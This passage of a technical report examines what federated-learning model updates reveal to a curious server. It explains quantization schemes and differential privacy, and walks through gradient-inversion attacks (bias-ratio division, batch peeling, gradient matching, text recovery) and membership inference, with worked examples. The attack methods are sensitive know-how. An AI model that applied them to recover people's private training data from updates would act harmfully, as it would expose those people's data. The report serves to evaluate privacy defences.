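# Quantized model updates in federated learning: what they reveal to a curious server, and how local noise limits it

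## Quantized updates, the curious server and differential privacy

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that stays on many separate devices. Each client, such as a phone, hospital or sensor, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends a central server only the resulting change in the model's parameters. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with the photos and typed text on people's phones in mind. Google later used it for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard.

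The raw data never leaves the device, but the upload depends on it, so a curious server can try to infer the data from the upload. Gradient inversion reconstructs training examples from an upload, and membership inference tests whether a particular example was in the training data. Clients usually round their uploads to save bandwidth, and some also add random noise to hide their data. The rest of this report covers how much protection rounding gives by itself and how much noise a client still has to add.

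### One round of federated averaging

Write wₜ for the model at round t: a long list of numbers, its weights. The server picks some clients and sends them wₜ. Client k then runs stochastic gradient descent on its own data. It takes a small batch of examples, computes how the error on that batch changes with each weight (the gradient), moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. It ends with a trained model wₖ and uploads the update hₖ = wₖ − wₜ. The server averages the updates and applies the result:

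wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σₖ (nₖ/n) hₖ

Here nₖ is the number of examples on client k, and n is the total over the clients in the round. Suppose a client with 100 examples uploads 0.37 for one weight, and a client with 300 examples uploads −0.03. The server moves that weight by 0.25 × 0.37 − 0.75 × 0.03 = 0.07, sends out the new model, and the next round begins.

A client that takes only one step uploads its gradient, scaled by a step length that the server normally knows. With more local steps, the update combines gradients from a series of slightly different models. Clients send the change in weights rather than the trained weights because the change tends to become sparse as training converges (Gafni, Shlezinger and colleagues, 2021, *Federated Learning*). This hides nothing from the server, which can add the change to wₜ to recover the trained weights.

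McMahan and colleagues pointed out that an update can never hold more information than the raw data and will usually hold much less. But they also noted that if the model's inputs are word counts, the non-zero entries of a gradient show exactly which words the user typed. They concluded that clients must still place some trust in the server. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, states that the basic scheme has no formal privacy guarantee.

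### Why clients round, and three ways to do it

Uploading is the slow part of federated learning. *Federated Learning* (Konečný, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) cited average US broadband speeds of 55.0 megabits per second down and 18.9 up, and McMahan and colleagues expected phones to upload at one megabyte per second or less. Those figures are a decade old, but models have grown since then. One of the small image networks in the McMahan experiments has 1,663,370 weights. At the usual 32 bits per weight, its update is 6.7 megabytes and takes nearly seven seconds to upload at one megabyte per second. At one bit per weight, it takes a fifth of a second. For a model with a billion weights, the 32-bit upload takes over an hour every round.

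Quantization replaces each number in the update with one of a finite set of levels. The spacing between adjacent levels is the step size, Δ. For the 0.37 from above, we use Δ = 0.25.

Uniform quantization with nearest rounding sends the closest level. Since 0.37 lies 0.12 above 0.25 and 0.13 below 0.50, the client sends 0.25. The error is never more than half a step as long as the number lies within the quantizer's range. Numbers outside the range go to the outermost level, and engineers call this overloading. For a range from −γ to γ, Lang, Sofer and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Privacy Enhancement and Quantization in Federated Learning*, give the bit rate as log₂(2γ/Δ), so a range from −1 to 1 with Δ = 0.25 costs 3 bits per number. (The formula counts the eight steps. With both endpoints there are nine levels, and a real encoder has to drop one or spend slightly more.)

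Stochastic rounding picks one of the two neighbouring levels at random, with the closer level more likely. For 0.37, the client sends 0.50 with probability (0.37 − 0.25)/0.25 = 0.48 and 0.25 with probability 0.52. The average is 0.48 × 0.50 + 0.52 × 0.25 = 0.37, the original number. A single draw is noisier than nearest rounding, with a standard deviation of about 0.125 here, but the errors cancel across clients. If a hundred clients all hold 0.37, nearest rounding gives the server an average of 0.25, while stochastic rounding gives 0.37 plus or minus about 0.0125. *QSGD* (Alistarh, Grubic and colleagues, 2016) builds a well-known compression scheme on this rule. In one setting, the scheme needs about 2.8 bits per number instead of 32 and at most doubles the variance of the gradients.

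One-bit sign compression sends only whether the number is positive. The client sends "+" whether the number is 0.37, 0.0001 or 40. In *signSGD* (Bernstein, Wang and colleagues, 2018), the server takes a majority vote of the signs for each weight and moves the weight a fixed distance in the winning direction. The sign is a biased estimate of the number, since no amount of averaging recovers the magnitude. Bernstein and colleagues accepted this bias because, they argued, unbiased rounding becomes extremely noisy at one bit, increasing the variance by a factor of up to the square root of the number of weights.

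"One bit" is therefore ambiguous. Konečný and colleagues also describe a one-bit quantizer, but theirs is stochastic and picks at random between the smallest and largest values in the update. With extremes of −1 and 1, it turns 0.37 into 1 with probability 0.685, whereas a sign quantizer always gives 1. Whether this randomness protects anyone depends on who else knows the random outcome. In some schemes, the server can reproduce the random offsets (the dither) because it shares the seed with the client.

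Many quantizers also send a scale with the rounded numbers. The Konečný scheme needs the smallest and largest entries of the update, and QSGD sends the update's norm at full 32-bit precision. The server sees these values, which are computed from the client's data, so an account of what the rounding hides has to include them.

### Who is watching

The adversary in most of this literature is an honest-but-curious, or semi-honest, server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn about clients from everything it receives. *Compressed Private Aggregation for Scalable and Robust Federated Learning over Massive Networks* (2023) allows such a server to store each user's updates and analyse them separately, but not to change the model's architecture or send out parameters that differ from the real global model. The server knows the architecture, the loss function and the training algorithm. In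 every round a client joins, it sees that client's decoded update and the exact model the client started from. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, hides individual updates by showing the server only the sum of many.

A malicious server, unlike a curious one, alters the model. *Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks* (2024) describes an adversary that sends clients parameters designed to make their replies reveal more, though the replies are the same kind of message that a curious server receives. A malicious server can also create fake clients or choose who takes part, which undermines any protection that relies on a client being one of many.

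An outside eavesdropper on the connection can read the quantized message if the client does not encrypt the upload, though it lacks any seed that the client and server share. With ordinary encryption in transit, it learns little beyond the size and timing of messages. This encryption does not protect the update from the server, which holds the key.

A curious client sees the least. It receives the global model in the rounds it joins and can subtract one model from the next to get the combined update of everyone who took part in between. Removing its own contribution leaves the combined update of the others. This reveals little about any one client in a round of a thousand, but in a round of two it is the other client's update, scaled by a known weight.

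A design that defends against one of these adversaries may not defend against another. *Communication-Efficient and Privacy-Adaptable Mechanism* (2026) assumes a trusted server and protects clients from each other and from whoever gets the final model, so its guarantee does not cover a server that reads individual updates. By contrast, *Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation With Heterogeneous Client Quantization* (2026) assumes the curious server can pool what it sees with some of the clients.

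### Differential privacy, local and central

An old survey trick shows how randomness can protect an answer even from the person who collects it. Each respondent is asked "Have you ever cheated on an exam?" and secretly flips a coin. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they flip again and say yes for heads and no for tails. A cheater therefore says yes with probability 0.75 and a non-cheater with probability 0.25. One answer can change the surveyor's odds that a respondent cheated by at most a factor of three, but the surveyor can still easily estimate the share of cheaters from many answers. *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (Karmitsa, Airola and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to introduce the parameter ε (epsilon), the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, which here is ln 3, or about 1.1.

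Local differential privacy turns the idea into a definition. Let M be the whole randomized procedure by which a client turns its data into an upload. M satisfies ε-local differential privacy if, for any two possible inputs v and v′ and any set O of possible uploads,

Pr[M(v) ∈ O] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[M(v′) ∈ O].

A server that initially considers two datasets equally likely can end up assigning the correct one a probability of at most exp(ε)/(1 + exp(ε)), which is 73% for ε = 1 and 99.995% for ε = 10. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh et al., 2023) reports that deep learning work usually tolerates values of ε up to 10. At ε = 10, the worst-case bound rules out almost nothing, although a real attacker may learn far less than the bound permits.

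The probabilities in the definition come only from the client's randomness and apply to an observer who has no access to it. The inequality fails for a server that can regenerate the random numbers, because that server has no uncertainty about them.

The (ε, δ) form allows a small exception, δ (delta):

Pr[M(v) ∈ O] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[M(v′) ∈ O] + δ.

A client that uploads its raw data with probability δ and otherwise sends nothing satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy for every ε, even zero. With a million clients and δ = 10⁻⁵, about ten would upload their raw data in each round. The usual advice is to keep δ far below one over the number of records, or here the number of clients. Common noise mechanisms do not fail in this all-or-nothing way.

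Central differential privacy uses the same inequalities, but M now takes everyone's data as input and outputs the aggregate or the trained model, and v and v′ are two datasets that differ in one record or one client. In federated learning, the server usually runs M. It receives the updates, limits their size, sums them, and adds noise to the total. The guarantee protects clients from people who see the model but not from the server, which sees every update before adding noise.

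The central form is still used because it needs the least noise and so gives the most accurate results, according to NIST, the US standards agency, which also notes that it requires a data collector whom people trust. Under the local form, every client adds its own noise before sending its update, and all that noise ends up in the average, but the protection holds against both the server and anyone who intercepts the upload, as OpenDP's *The Local Model* states. It also holds against a malicious server, provided the client's own software does the clipping and adds the noise, because the inequality covers every pair of inputs whatever model the server sent out.

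### Sensitivity, clipping and the two standard noises

The amount of noise a client needs depends on how much its upload could change if its data were different. Sensitivity is the largest possible change, defined as the maximum of ‖f(v) − f(v′)‖ over all permitted pairs of inputs v and v′, where f is the computation before noise is added. The ℓ₁ sensitivity, s₁, measures this change as the sum of absolute differences, and the ℓ₂ sensitivity, s₂, measures it as straight-line distance.

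The gradient of a neural network has no built-in size limit, so its sensitivity may be infinite. To bound it, the client picks a cap C and clips its update h to h · min(1, C/‖h‖₂), which shortens any update longer than C to length C without changing its direction. With C = 1, the update (3, 4), of length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). Two clipped updates of length C that point in opposite directions are 2C apart, so s₂ is 2C when any update may replace any other. Lowering C reduces the noise needed but distorts more updates.

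The Laplace mechanism adds to each number an independent draw z with density (1/2b) exp(−|z|/b), where b = s₁/ε. It gives pure ε-differential privacy. (Lang and colleagues print this theorem with the ℓ₂ distance. For a single number the two agree, but for a vector one has to use s₁ or the noise falls short.) The Gaussian mechanism adds normal noise with standard deviation

σ = s₂ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

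It gives only the (ε, δ) form, and this classical formula holds only for ε below 1. Other versions cover larger values.

People use the Gaussian anyway because it adds far less noise than Laplace when an update has many weights. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, a single number between −1 and 1 has a sensitivity of 2 under both measures, and Laplace noise has the smaller standard deviation, about 5.7 against 19.4 for the Gaussian. For an update with a million weights, clipped to length 1, the ℓ₂ sensitivity is still 2, so the Gaussian noise on each weight stays at 19.4. The ℓ₁ sensitivity can reach 2,000, which raises the Laplace noise to about 5,700 per weight. Even 19.4 is enormous next to an update of length at most 1, so such uploads are usable only when averaged over a great many clients.

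### Rounding after the noise, and repeating the upload

Once an output is differentially private, no further computation can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the original data again. This post-processing rule covers both an attacker's analysis and compression. In *The Effect of Quantization in Federated Learning* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), each client clips its update, adds Gaussian noise, quantizes the result and uploads it. The upload is therefore at least as private as the noisy update before quantization, whatever the step size.

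A client can easily break the condition against going back to the data by accident. If it sets the quantizer's range from the smallest and largest entries of its update before adding noise, and sends that range to the server, the upload includes information that has no noise protecting it. A range fixed in advance, or computed from the noisy update, avoids the problem.

Repetition does weaken the guarantee. Under basic composition the parameters add up, so a hundred rounds at ε = 0.1 each give ε = 10 for a client that joins them all. Advanced composition gives a better bound in exchange for a little extra δ: k uses of an (ε, δ) mechanism satisfy (ε′, kδ + δ′), with

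ε′ = √(2k ln(1/δ′)) · ε + kε(exp(ε) − 1).

For the same hundred rounds and δ′ = 10⁻⁵, this comes to about 5.9. Rényi differential privacy, which Kang and colleagues use, usually gives an even tighter bound. It tracks a different measure of distance between output distributions and converts the result to (ε, δ) at the end.

Composition also applies within a single upload. If a client protects each of a thousand numbers separately at ε = 1, the basic rule gives only ε = 1,000 for the whole update. The meaning of a reported ε therefore depends on whether it covers one number, one upload or the whole training run. Lang and colleagues state that theirs applies to each round separately.

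### One example or a client's whole dataset

The definitions do not specify what may differ between v and v′. Under example-level protection, the two datasets differ in a single training example, such as one photo. Under client-level (or user-level) protection, they may differ in everything the client holds.

Hiding a client's whole dataset takes much more noise than hiding one photo. Suppose a client with 500 photos clips the gradient of each photo to length C and averages them. Swapping one photo moves the average by at most 2C/500, while swapping all of them can move it by 2C, so client-level noise is 500 times as strong. Photo-level noise hides whether a given photo was there, but it may not hide what the photos have in common, such as the face in most of them. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) makes this point about users whose examples share features,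 and recommends making the user the unit of privacy in such cases.

One can convert an example-level guarantee to a client-level one, but the result is seldom useful. If a client holds at most k examples, an (ε, δ) guarantee at the example level implies a (kε, k·exp(kε)·δ) guarantee for the client. Ponomareva and colleagues show that with k = 20, ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴, the client-level guarantee is ε = 40 and δ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁶. Clipping the whole update and scaling the noise to the clipping bound gives client-level protection directly.

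The word "local" does not specify whether the privacy guarantee covers a single data sample or a client's whole dataset. The survey *Advances and Open Problems* defines the local model of differential privacy over any two datasets a client might hold, which is client-level protection. Lang and colleagues introduce local differential privacy as a measure of what leaks about a single data sample, but then require their mechanism to satisfy it with respect to the client's dataset. When the unit is unclear, the reader can check how the sensitivity was computed, since the noise protects only against the changes in the data used in that computation.

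## How a server recovers training data from an update

A curious server is most likely to recover training data when the client uploads its update at full precision and without noise. A test of rounding or noise must start from this case, because an attack that fails on an unprotected update cannot show that a defence works. For some networks, the server can compute the client's input directly from the gradient with one division.

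### Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient

In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives the whole input x. Neuron j multiplies each number in x by a weight, adds a bias and gets zⱼ = wⱼ · x + bⱼ. The usual activation function, ReLU, passes zⱼ on if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Let ℓ be the error on this example, and let cⱼ = ∂ℓ/∂zⱼ be the rate at which the error changes with zⱼ. Since ∂zⱼ/∂wⱼ = x and ∂zⱼ/∂bⱼ = 1, the chain rule gives

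∂ℓ/∂wⱼ = cⱼ x and ∂ℓ/∂bⱼ = cⱼ.

Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient cancels the factor cⱼ and leaves x. The server therefore does not need to know cⱼ, which depends on the label and on every later layer. However, cⱼ must be non-zero, so the neuron must be active.

For example, if an image has three pixels, (0.2, 0.7, 0.5), and a neuron has weights (1, −1, 2) and bias 0.1, then z = 0.6 and the neuron is active. If c is −0.4, the client's weight gradient is (−0.08, −0.28, −0.20) and its bias gradient is −0.4. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient returns the three pixels exactly. A client that takes one step of size 0.01 uploads these four numbers multiplied by −0.01, which leaves the ratios unchanged. Clipping the whole update also scales all four numbers equally, so clipping without noise gives no protection here.

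Suppose the client's batch has a second image, (0.9, 0.1, 0.3), which activates the same neuron with c = 0.1. The weight gradients add up to (0.01, −0.27, −0.17) and the bias gradients to −0.3. (Averaging over the batch would halve these sums but leave their ratio unchanged.) The ratio is about (−0.03, 0.90, 0.57), which is four thirds of the first image minus one third of the second. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, 2026) shows that, in general, the ratio is a mixture of the inputs with coefficients that add up to one and may be negative. A pixel cannot be negative, so the server can tell that this result is not a real image.

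### Peeling a batch apart

Earlier attacks of this kind recovered only the examples that had some neuron to themselves. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) reports that one of them recovered about half of a batch of 100, even with a server that tampered with the weights. The paper's own attack uses the recovered examples to isolate others. Suppose another neuron responds only to the first image. The server recovers that image, runs it through its own copy of the model, calculates what it contributed to every gradient, and subtracts this. For the mixed neuron above, the subtraction leaves (0.09, 0.01, 0.03) and 0.1, and dividing the three values by 0.1 gives the second image. Each subtraction can isolate further examples, so the server repeats the process until no neuron isolates anything new. Decoders for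 some error-correcting codes rebuild lost data the same way.

To subtract an image, the server also needs its label. It tries every label, computes the bias gradient that the candidate image would produce with each, and keeps the label that matches. If no label matches, the candidate is a mixture and the server discards it. This check lets the server identify genuine recoveries without having seen the data.

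Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi tested this on a two-layer network with 1,000 hidden neurons. With an honest-but-curious server, it recovered the following shares of a batch from one upload:

| Dataset | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photos) | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
| ImageNet (photos) | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.9% | 88.1% | 26.8% |
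| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 100% | 72.2% | 4.8% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photos) | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| HARUS (phone motion sensors) | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| EMNIST (handwritten characters) | 67.2% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

The paper's headline recovery rate of 94 to 100% for batches of up to 128 holds for only two of the eight datasets, ImageNet and CIFAR-100. A server that also tampers with the first layer's biases does better, recovering over 90% at batch sizes of several hundred on many of the datasets.

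The attack depends on neurons that activate on very few images. If every neuron had an even chance of activating on every image, the probability that a given neuron activates on exactly one image in a batch of 100 would be about 10⁻²⁸. In practice, a neuron whose weights point away from the average image activates only on unusual ones, so the server recovers those first. An average recovery rate therefore understates the risk for people whose data is unusual. In one batch of 256 images, successive passes recovered 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 images, then the process stalled at a total of 61.

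### Gradient matching

Many image models do not begin with a fully connected layer. For these, the server can search for an image whose gradient matches the observed gradient g. It starts with a random image x′ and uses the model it sent to the client to compute the gradient g(x′) that this image would have produced. It then calculates how each pixel of x′ affects the mismatch between g(x′) and g, and shifts all the pixels slightly to reduce it. After thousands of repetitions, x′ may look like the client's image.

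The simplest measure of mismatch is the squared distance:

D(x′) = ‖g(x′) − g‖²

Many later attacks use the cosine distance instead, which compares the directions of the two gradients and ignores their lengths, and add a penalty on unnatural images:

D(x′) = 1 − ⟨g(x′), g⟩ / (‖g(x′)‖ ‖g‖) + λ · TV(x′)

TV stands for total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. It is high for static and low for most photographs. The weight of this term is λ.

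A model with a single weight shows why the penalty helps. Suppose the weight is 2, so the model predicts 2x for an input x, and the correct answer is 1. With the error ½(2x − 1)², the gradient with respect to the weight is (2x − 1)x, so a client with x = 0.8 uploads 0.48. A server that starts from x′ = 0.5 gets a gradient of 0, raises x′ to reduce the squared distance from the upload, and reaches 0.8 after a few steps. But a server that starts from x′ = 0 lowers x′ instead and ends at −0.3, which also gives a gradient of exactly 0.48. To choose between the two answers, the server needs other information about the data, for example that brightness is never negative. Total variation provides such a constraint for images, and a stronger one restricts the search to the outputs of an image generator trained on similar pictures.

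### The attacks of 2019 to 2021

Deep Leakage from Gradients (DLG), published in 2019, used the squared distance and no prior. According to *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Huang, Gupta et al., 2021), DLG recovered up to eight small images at a time from simple networks but did not scale to large images or to bigger models with ReLU activations.

In 2020, iDLG added a way to recover the label of a single example. With the standard classification loss, the gradient for each output score is the predicted probability of that class, with one subtracted if it is the true class. If the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and the first is correct, the gradients are −0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. The true class is the one with the negative gradient.

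Inverting Gradients, also from 2020, introduced the cosine objective with total variation. It recovered a single ImageNet photo, and low-resolution images from batches of up to 100. GradInversion (2021) used a prior based on batch normalization (BatchNorm) to improve results on large images. BatchNorm layers rescale the values inside a network by their mean and variance.

Huang and colleagues found that the Inverting Gradients code gave the attacker the labels and the exact BatchNorm mean and variance of the client's batch, both of which a server may lack. When they withheld the exact statistics, the attack no longer produced a recognizable ImageNet image, and its reconstructions of a batch of 16 small images lost detail. Labels are also harder to infer when several images in the batch share one, because the known methods do not recover how many images have that label.

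### Why the 2025 and 2026 image results disagree

In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) examined gradient matching in realistic settings and concluded that it is unlikely to recover images from modern models. They gave the attacker a batch of one image, one local step and the correct label. Of five standard ImageNet models, only Swin-T, a type of vision transformer, leaked a partly recognizable picture, and with a second image in the batch, the attack recovered only noise. The attack also failed on three object detectors, which had never been tested before, when the clients trained normally.

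Set beside the peeling results, this looks like a contradiction, but the set-ups differ in almost everything except the number of local steps:

| | Valadi and colleagues | Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Gradient matching, no learned prior | Division and subtraction |
| Model | Modern image classifiers and detectors, ResNet-18 | Two-layer network |
| First layer | Convolution or patches | Fully connected, with ReLU |
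| Weights | Mostly trained | Random |
| Batch size | Mostly 1 | 64 to 1,024 |
| Local steps | 1 | 1 |
| Normalization | Various, in training and inference mode | None |
| Labels | Given to the attacker | Recovered by the attacker |

The first layer explains much of the gap. ViT-B/16, another vision transformer, cuts a 224 × 224 image into 196 patches and applies the same weights to each. Even for a single image, the gradient of those weights sums contributions from 196 patches, and no ReLU at that point switches off all but one. Convolutional layers mix positions in a similar way, and Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave them to future work. Batch size cannot explain the gap, because peeling succeeds on far larger batches.

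Whether a server can recover images also depends on the mode of the model's BatchNorm layers. In training mode, a BatchNorm layer uses the mean and variance of the client's current batch, which makes the gradient depend on the image in a more complicated way. In inference mode, it uses fixed values from earlier rounds. Valadi and colleagues could reconstruct images from the standard ResNet-18 and the detector YOLOv8-nano in inference mode, but not in training mode. A small change to the ResNet-18 design, normalizing before each convolution instead of after, was enough to make it leak images in training mode, in batches of 16.

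BatchNorm can also leak data through values that a client uploads with the gradient. In many systems, the client sends back the layer's running mean, which by default is nine tenths of the old value plus one tenth of the current batch's mean. If the server sent out 0.50 and receives 0.53, the batch's mean was 10 × 0.53 − 9 × 0.50 = 0.80. This calculation is exact only when the client takes a single local step. Valadi and colleagues used it to strengthen the attack. A client can prevent this leak by not uploading these values.

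An attack can fail because the gradient lacks the information or because the search gets stuck. To distinguish these causes, Valadi and colleagues moved in a straight line from random noise to the true image and checked along the way whether a step towards the image reduced the mismatch more than random steps of equal length. For the three detectors in training mode, a random step reduced it more at 88 to 97% of the points, so the mismatch could not guide the search towards the image. On full-size ImageNet inputs, however, the check did not distinguish vulnerable models from resistant ones, so the evidence for resistance there comes mainly from failed attacks. Each setting also used only one target image.

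Peeling has been shown only on untrained weights, with 64-bit arithmetic, but training does not remove the leak. Bouros and Liavas trained a three-layer fully connected network for 20 epochs, then used gradient matching while requiring the guesses to fit the mixtures from the division. They measured the results with LPIPS, a score that is lower when two images look more alike. On batches of 128 small ImageNet pictures, their best variant scored 0.09, against 0.41 for Inverting Gradients. The network used LeakyReLU, which never switches a neuron off completely. With ordinary ReLU, the same variant scored 0.66 because so few neurons in the second layer stayed active.

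Valadi and colleagues left out closed-form attacks partly because these usually need a server that alters the model, although passive peeling does not. Their result is therefore good evidence about gradient matching on standard image models, but little evidence about a small network whose first layer is fully connected, which is a common choice for tabular data. They cite a Swedish pilot project in which two healthcare providers jointly trained models on tabular data to predict readmission after heart failure. The project was not extended after the privacy authority warned that the uploaded weights might expose patients.

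In the same study, the mismatch for YOLOv8-nano varied by only about 10⁻¹⁰ between noise and the true image, so the attack failed in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic but worked in 64-bit. SSIM, a score that is higher for more similar images, was a poor guide to success, so testers should also look at the reconstructed images. A recognizable ResNet-18 reconstruction scored 0.054, while a SwinV2-T result with no visible objects scored 0.338.

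### Several local steps

When a client takes several steps, the server sees only the starting and final weights. Under plain gradient descent, if only one example ever activates a neuron, dividing the neuron's total weight change by its total bias change still recovers x, because each step adds cx to the weights and c to the bias, for some number c that can vary between steps. Subtracting a recovered example is harder, since its contribution at each step depends on weights that the server never saw.

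Gradient matching is also harder when the client takes several local steps. Recent attacks fit a stand-in model on the path between the two known endpoints of local training and match its gradient to the whole update. In *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning*, Ghosh and Bhattacharya (2026) instead combine gradients from several points along a curved path, and recover images more faithfully than the best single-point method. A designer should therefore not count extra local steps as a defence.

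### Low-rank adapters

Clients that fine-tune a large model often train only a small add-on. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, where B and A are two thin matrices. For a 384 × 384 matrix and a rank of 16, the client uploads 12,288 numbers instead of 147,456, so the server has fewer values to match when it tries to recover the training data.

Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, attacked a vision transformer trained with one image per batch and one local step. Their baseline attack searches the outputs of an image generator and reached an average SSIM of 0.34 on CIFAR-10. Many of its reconstructions had the right patches in the wrong places. A vision transformer marks each patch's position with a learned vector, and if these vectors are frozen, the upload has no gradients for them. The researchers then had the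 server specify a model with extra trainable position vectors in every block after the first. This improved the reconstructions, raising SSIM to 0.79 and lowering LPIPS from 0.12 to 0.022.

The paper describes this server as honest-but-curious because the server announces the architecture before training and then follows the protocol. That is a stronger adversary than one that must accept a given model, so 0.34 is the fairer figure for an ordinary adapter. Both figures depend on a generator trained on similar images. With the extra vectors, the attack reached 0.63 on batches of four, but only 0.22 to 0.24 with 16 images per client and several local steps. Lowering the rank to 16 did not stop the attack. A client that receives a model with unusual trainable parts has reason to ask what the gradients of those parts expose.

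### Text

Text models leak through much the same algebra as the fully connected layer. A transformer turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector. If Z is the matrix with one such vector per row, an attention layer computes Q = ZW, and the gradient of its weights is

∂ℓ/∂W = Zᵀ (∂ℓ/∂Q).

Every column of this gradient is a weighted sum of the token vectors. Suppose each vector has three numbers and the client's text has two tokens. The columns then all lie in the plane through those two vectors. The server can measure how far the vector of each token in the vocabulary is from this plane and rule out any token whose vector is far from it. DAGER, an attack from 2024, uses this test to recover whole batches exactly. It works only if the batch has fewer tokens than each vector has numbers. Otherwise, the columns can span the entire space, and the test can't rule out any token. With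 LoRA, as Badiya and colleagues note, the number of tokens must not exceed the rank.

*SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) recovers a batch of text by assembling many candidate sentences and then picking the few whose gradients add up to the observed one. Li and Li tested it on the language model GPT-J-6B with batches of 16 film reviews of up to 512 tokens each. Such a batch can reach 8,192 tokens, twice the model's vector length of 4,096. SOMP scored 76.4 and DAGER, another attack, scored 31.6 on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words shared with the original, in order, on a scale to 100. SOMP still recovered meaningful text from batches of 128, and a good deal of text after several local training steps.

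*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) replaces DAGER's pass-or-fail test with a gradual search that moves a trial vector towards the right subspace and then takes the nearest token. This makes the attack less sensitive to rounding and noise. On Google's Gemma-3-4B, it slightly outperformed DAGER on unprotected gradients. On EmbeddingGemma-300M, a model in which every token's representation depends on the whole sequence, it recovered about 60% of the tokens, by the ROUGE-1 score, from batches of up to 16 sequences. The server in these tests did not use the embedding layer's gradient, which can directly show which words a client typed. The doubts about image reconstruction in modern models do not apply to text.

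### Membership inference

A server that cannot reconstruct any training data may still be able to test whether a particular record was used. Suppose it has a patient's scan and wants to know whether a hospital trained on it. The server first picks a number t that should differ if the hospital did, such as the cosine similarity between the uploaded update and the gradient computed on that scan alone.

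It then needs to know which values of t to expect. It takes data similar to the client's and imitates the client's local training many times, half the time with the record included and half the time without it. People call these imitations shadow models. The server computes t for each one, fits a normal distribution to each half, and compares how well the two explain the value from the real upload:

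Λ = p(t | record included) / p(t | record absent)

Suppose the similarity averages 0.10 with the record and 0.02 without it, with a standard deviation of 0.02 in both cases, and the real upload gives 0.08. This is one standard deviation below the first average and three above the second, so Λ = exp(−0.5)/exp(−4.5), or about 55. If the probability of membership was initially 50%, it is now 98%. Flagging every record that scores 0.08 or above would catch 84% of the records in the data and wrongly flag 0.13% of those that were not. Testers should report these two rates together at a low false-alarm rate, because an attack can look close to chance on average and still identify a few records with near certainty.

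The shadow models correct for unusual records. A blurred scan may produce a large error whether or not the hospital trained on it, so a single error threshold for all records would misclassify it. A federated server needs fairly little compute to train shadow models, because it already has the starting model and the training procedure and has to simulate only one client's round. The method's main weakness is that the server also needs data similar to the client's.

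Pure ε-differential privacy for replacing that record caps Λ at exp(ε), whichever t the server picks.

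## What quantization removes and what it leaves

The attacks described so far mostly start from an update with 32 or 64 bits per number. A client that quantizes its update discards most of those bits, but attacks designed for rounded gradients can still recover images, even when only the one-bit sign of each number is left. For several years, published tests suggested that quantization was enough to stop reconstruction, but they used attacks designed for exact gradients.

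### Counting the bits

At one bit per weight, the update for a network with 170,000 weights is 170,000 bits long. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three 8-bit values per pixel, or 32 × 32 × 3 × 8 = 24,576 bits. The update therefore has room for almost seven such images.

An upload large enough to hold the images may still not contain them, because many of its bits may repeat each other. The three-pixel image from the division attack, (0.2, 0.7, 0.5), produced weight gradients of (−0.08, −0.28, −0.20) and a bias gradient of −0.4. All four are negative, and their signs would match for any image without a completely black pixel, since the weight gradients are the pixel values multiplied by one number, c. The four bits therefore reveal only the sign of c. If the first layer of the network has 3,072 inputs and 50 neurons, it accounts for 153,650 of the 170,000 bits, but for a single image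 with no completely black pixel, those bits carry at most 50 bits of information.

This no longer holds if the client subtracts the average brightness from every pixel before training, as many clients do. The same image then becomes roughly (−0.27, 0.23, 0.03), and the signs of the weight gradients become (+, −, −). The server can compare these with the sign of the bias gradient to tell which pixels are darker than average and which are brighter, which gives it a silhouette of the image.

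The count can also make an upload look safer than it is, because photographs are far from random. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, and a server that exploits this needs far fewer than 24,576 bits to produce a good likeness. If an image did consist of K random bits, a server that received B bits could guess it exactly with probability at most 2^(B−K), which is negligible when B is much smaller than K.

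### What rounding does to the two main attacks

In the division attack, rounding adds an error to each pixel. With a step size of 0.1, the gradients above become (−0.1, −0.3, −0.2) and −0.4, and dividing gives (0.25, 0.75, 0.5), which is close to the original. A step size of 0.25 gives (0, 0.5, 0.5). A server can often reduce the error by averaging the ratios from several active neurons. Each neuron multiplies the same image by a different c, so the rounding errors differ and partly cancel. Separating a batch is harder. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi identify a genuine recovery by checking that its gradients match the upload, and the server would have to allow for some mismatch if the upload were rounded.

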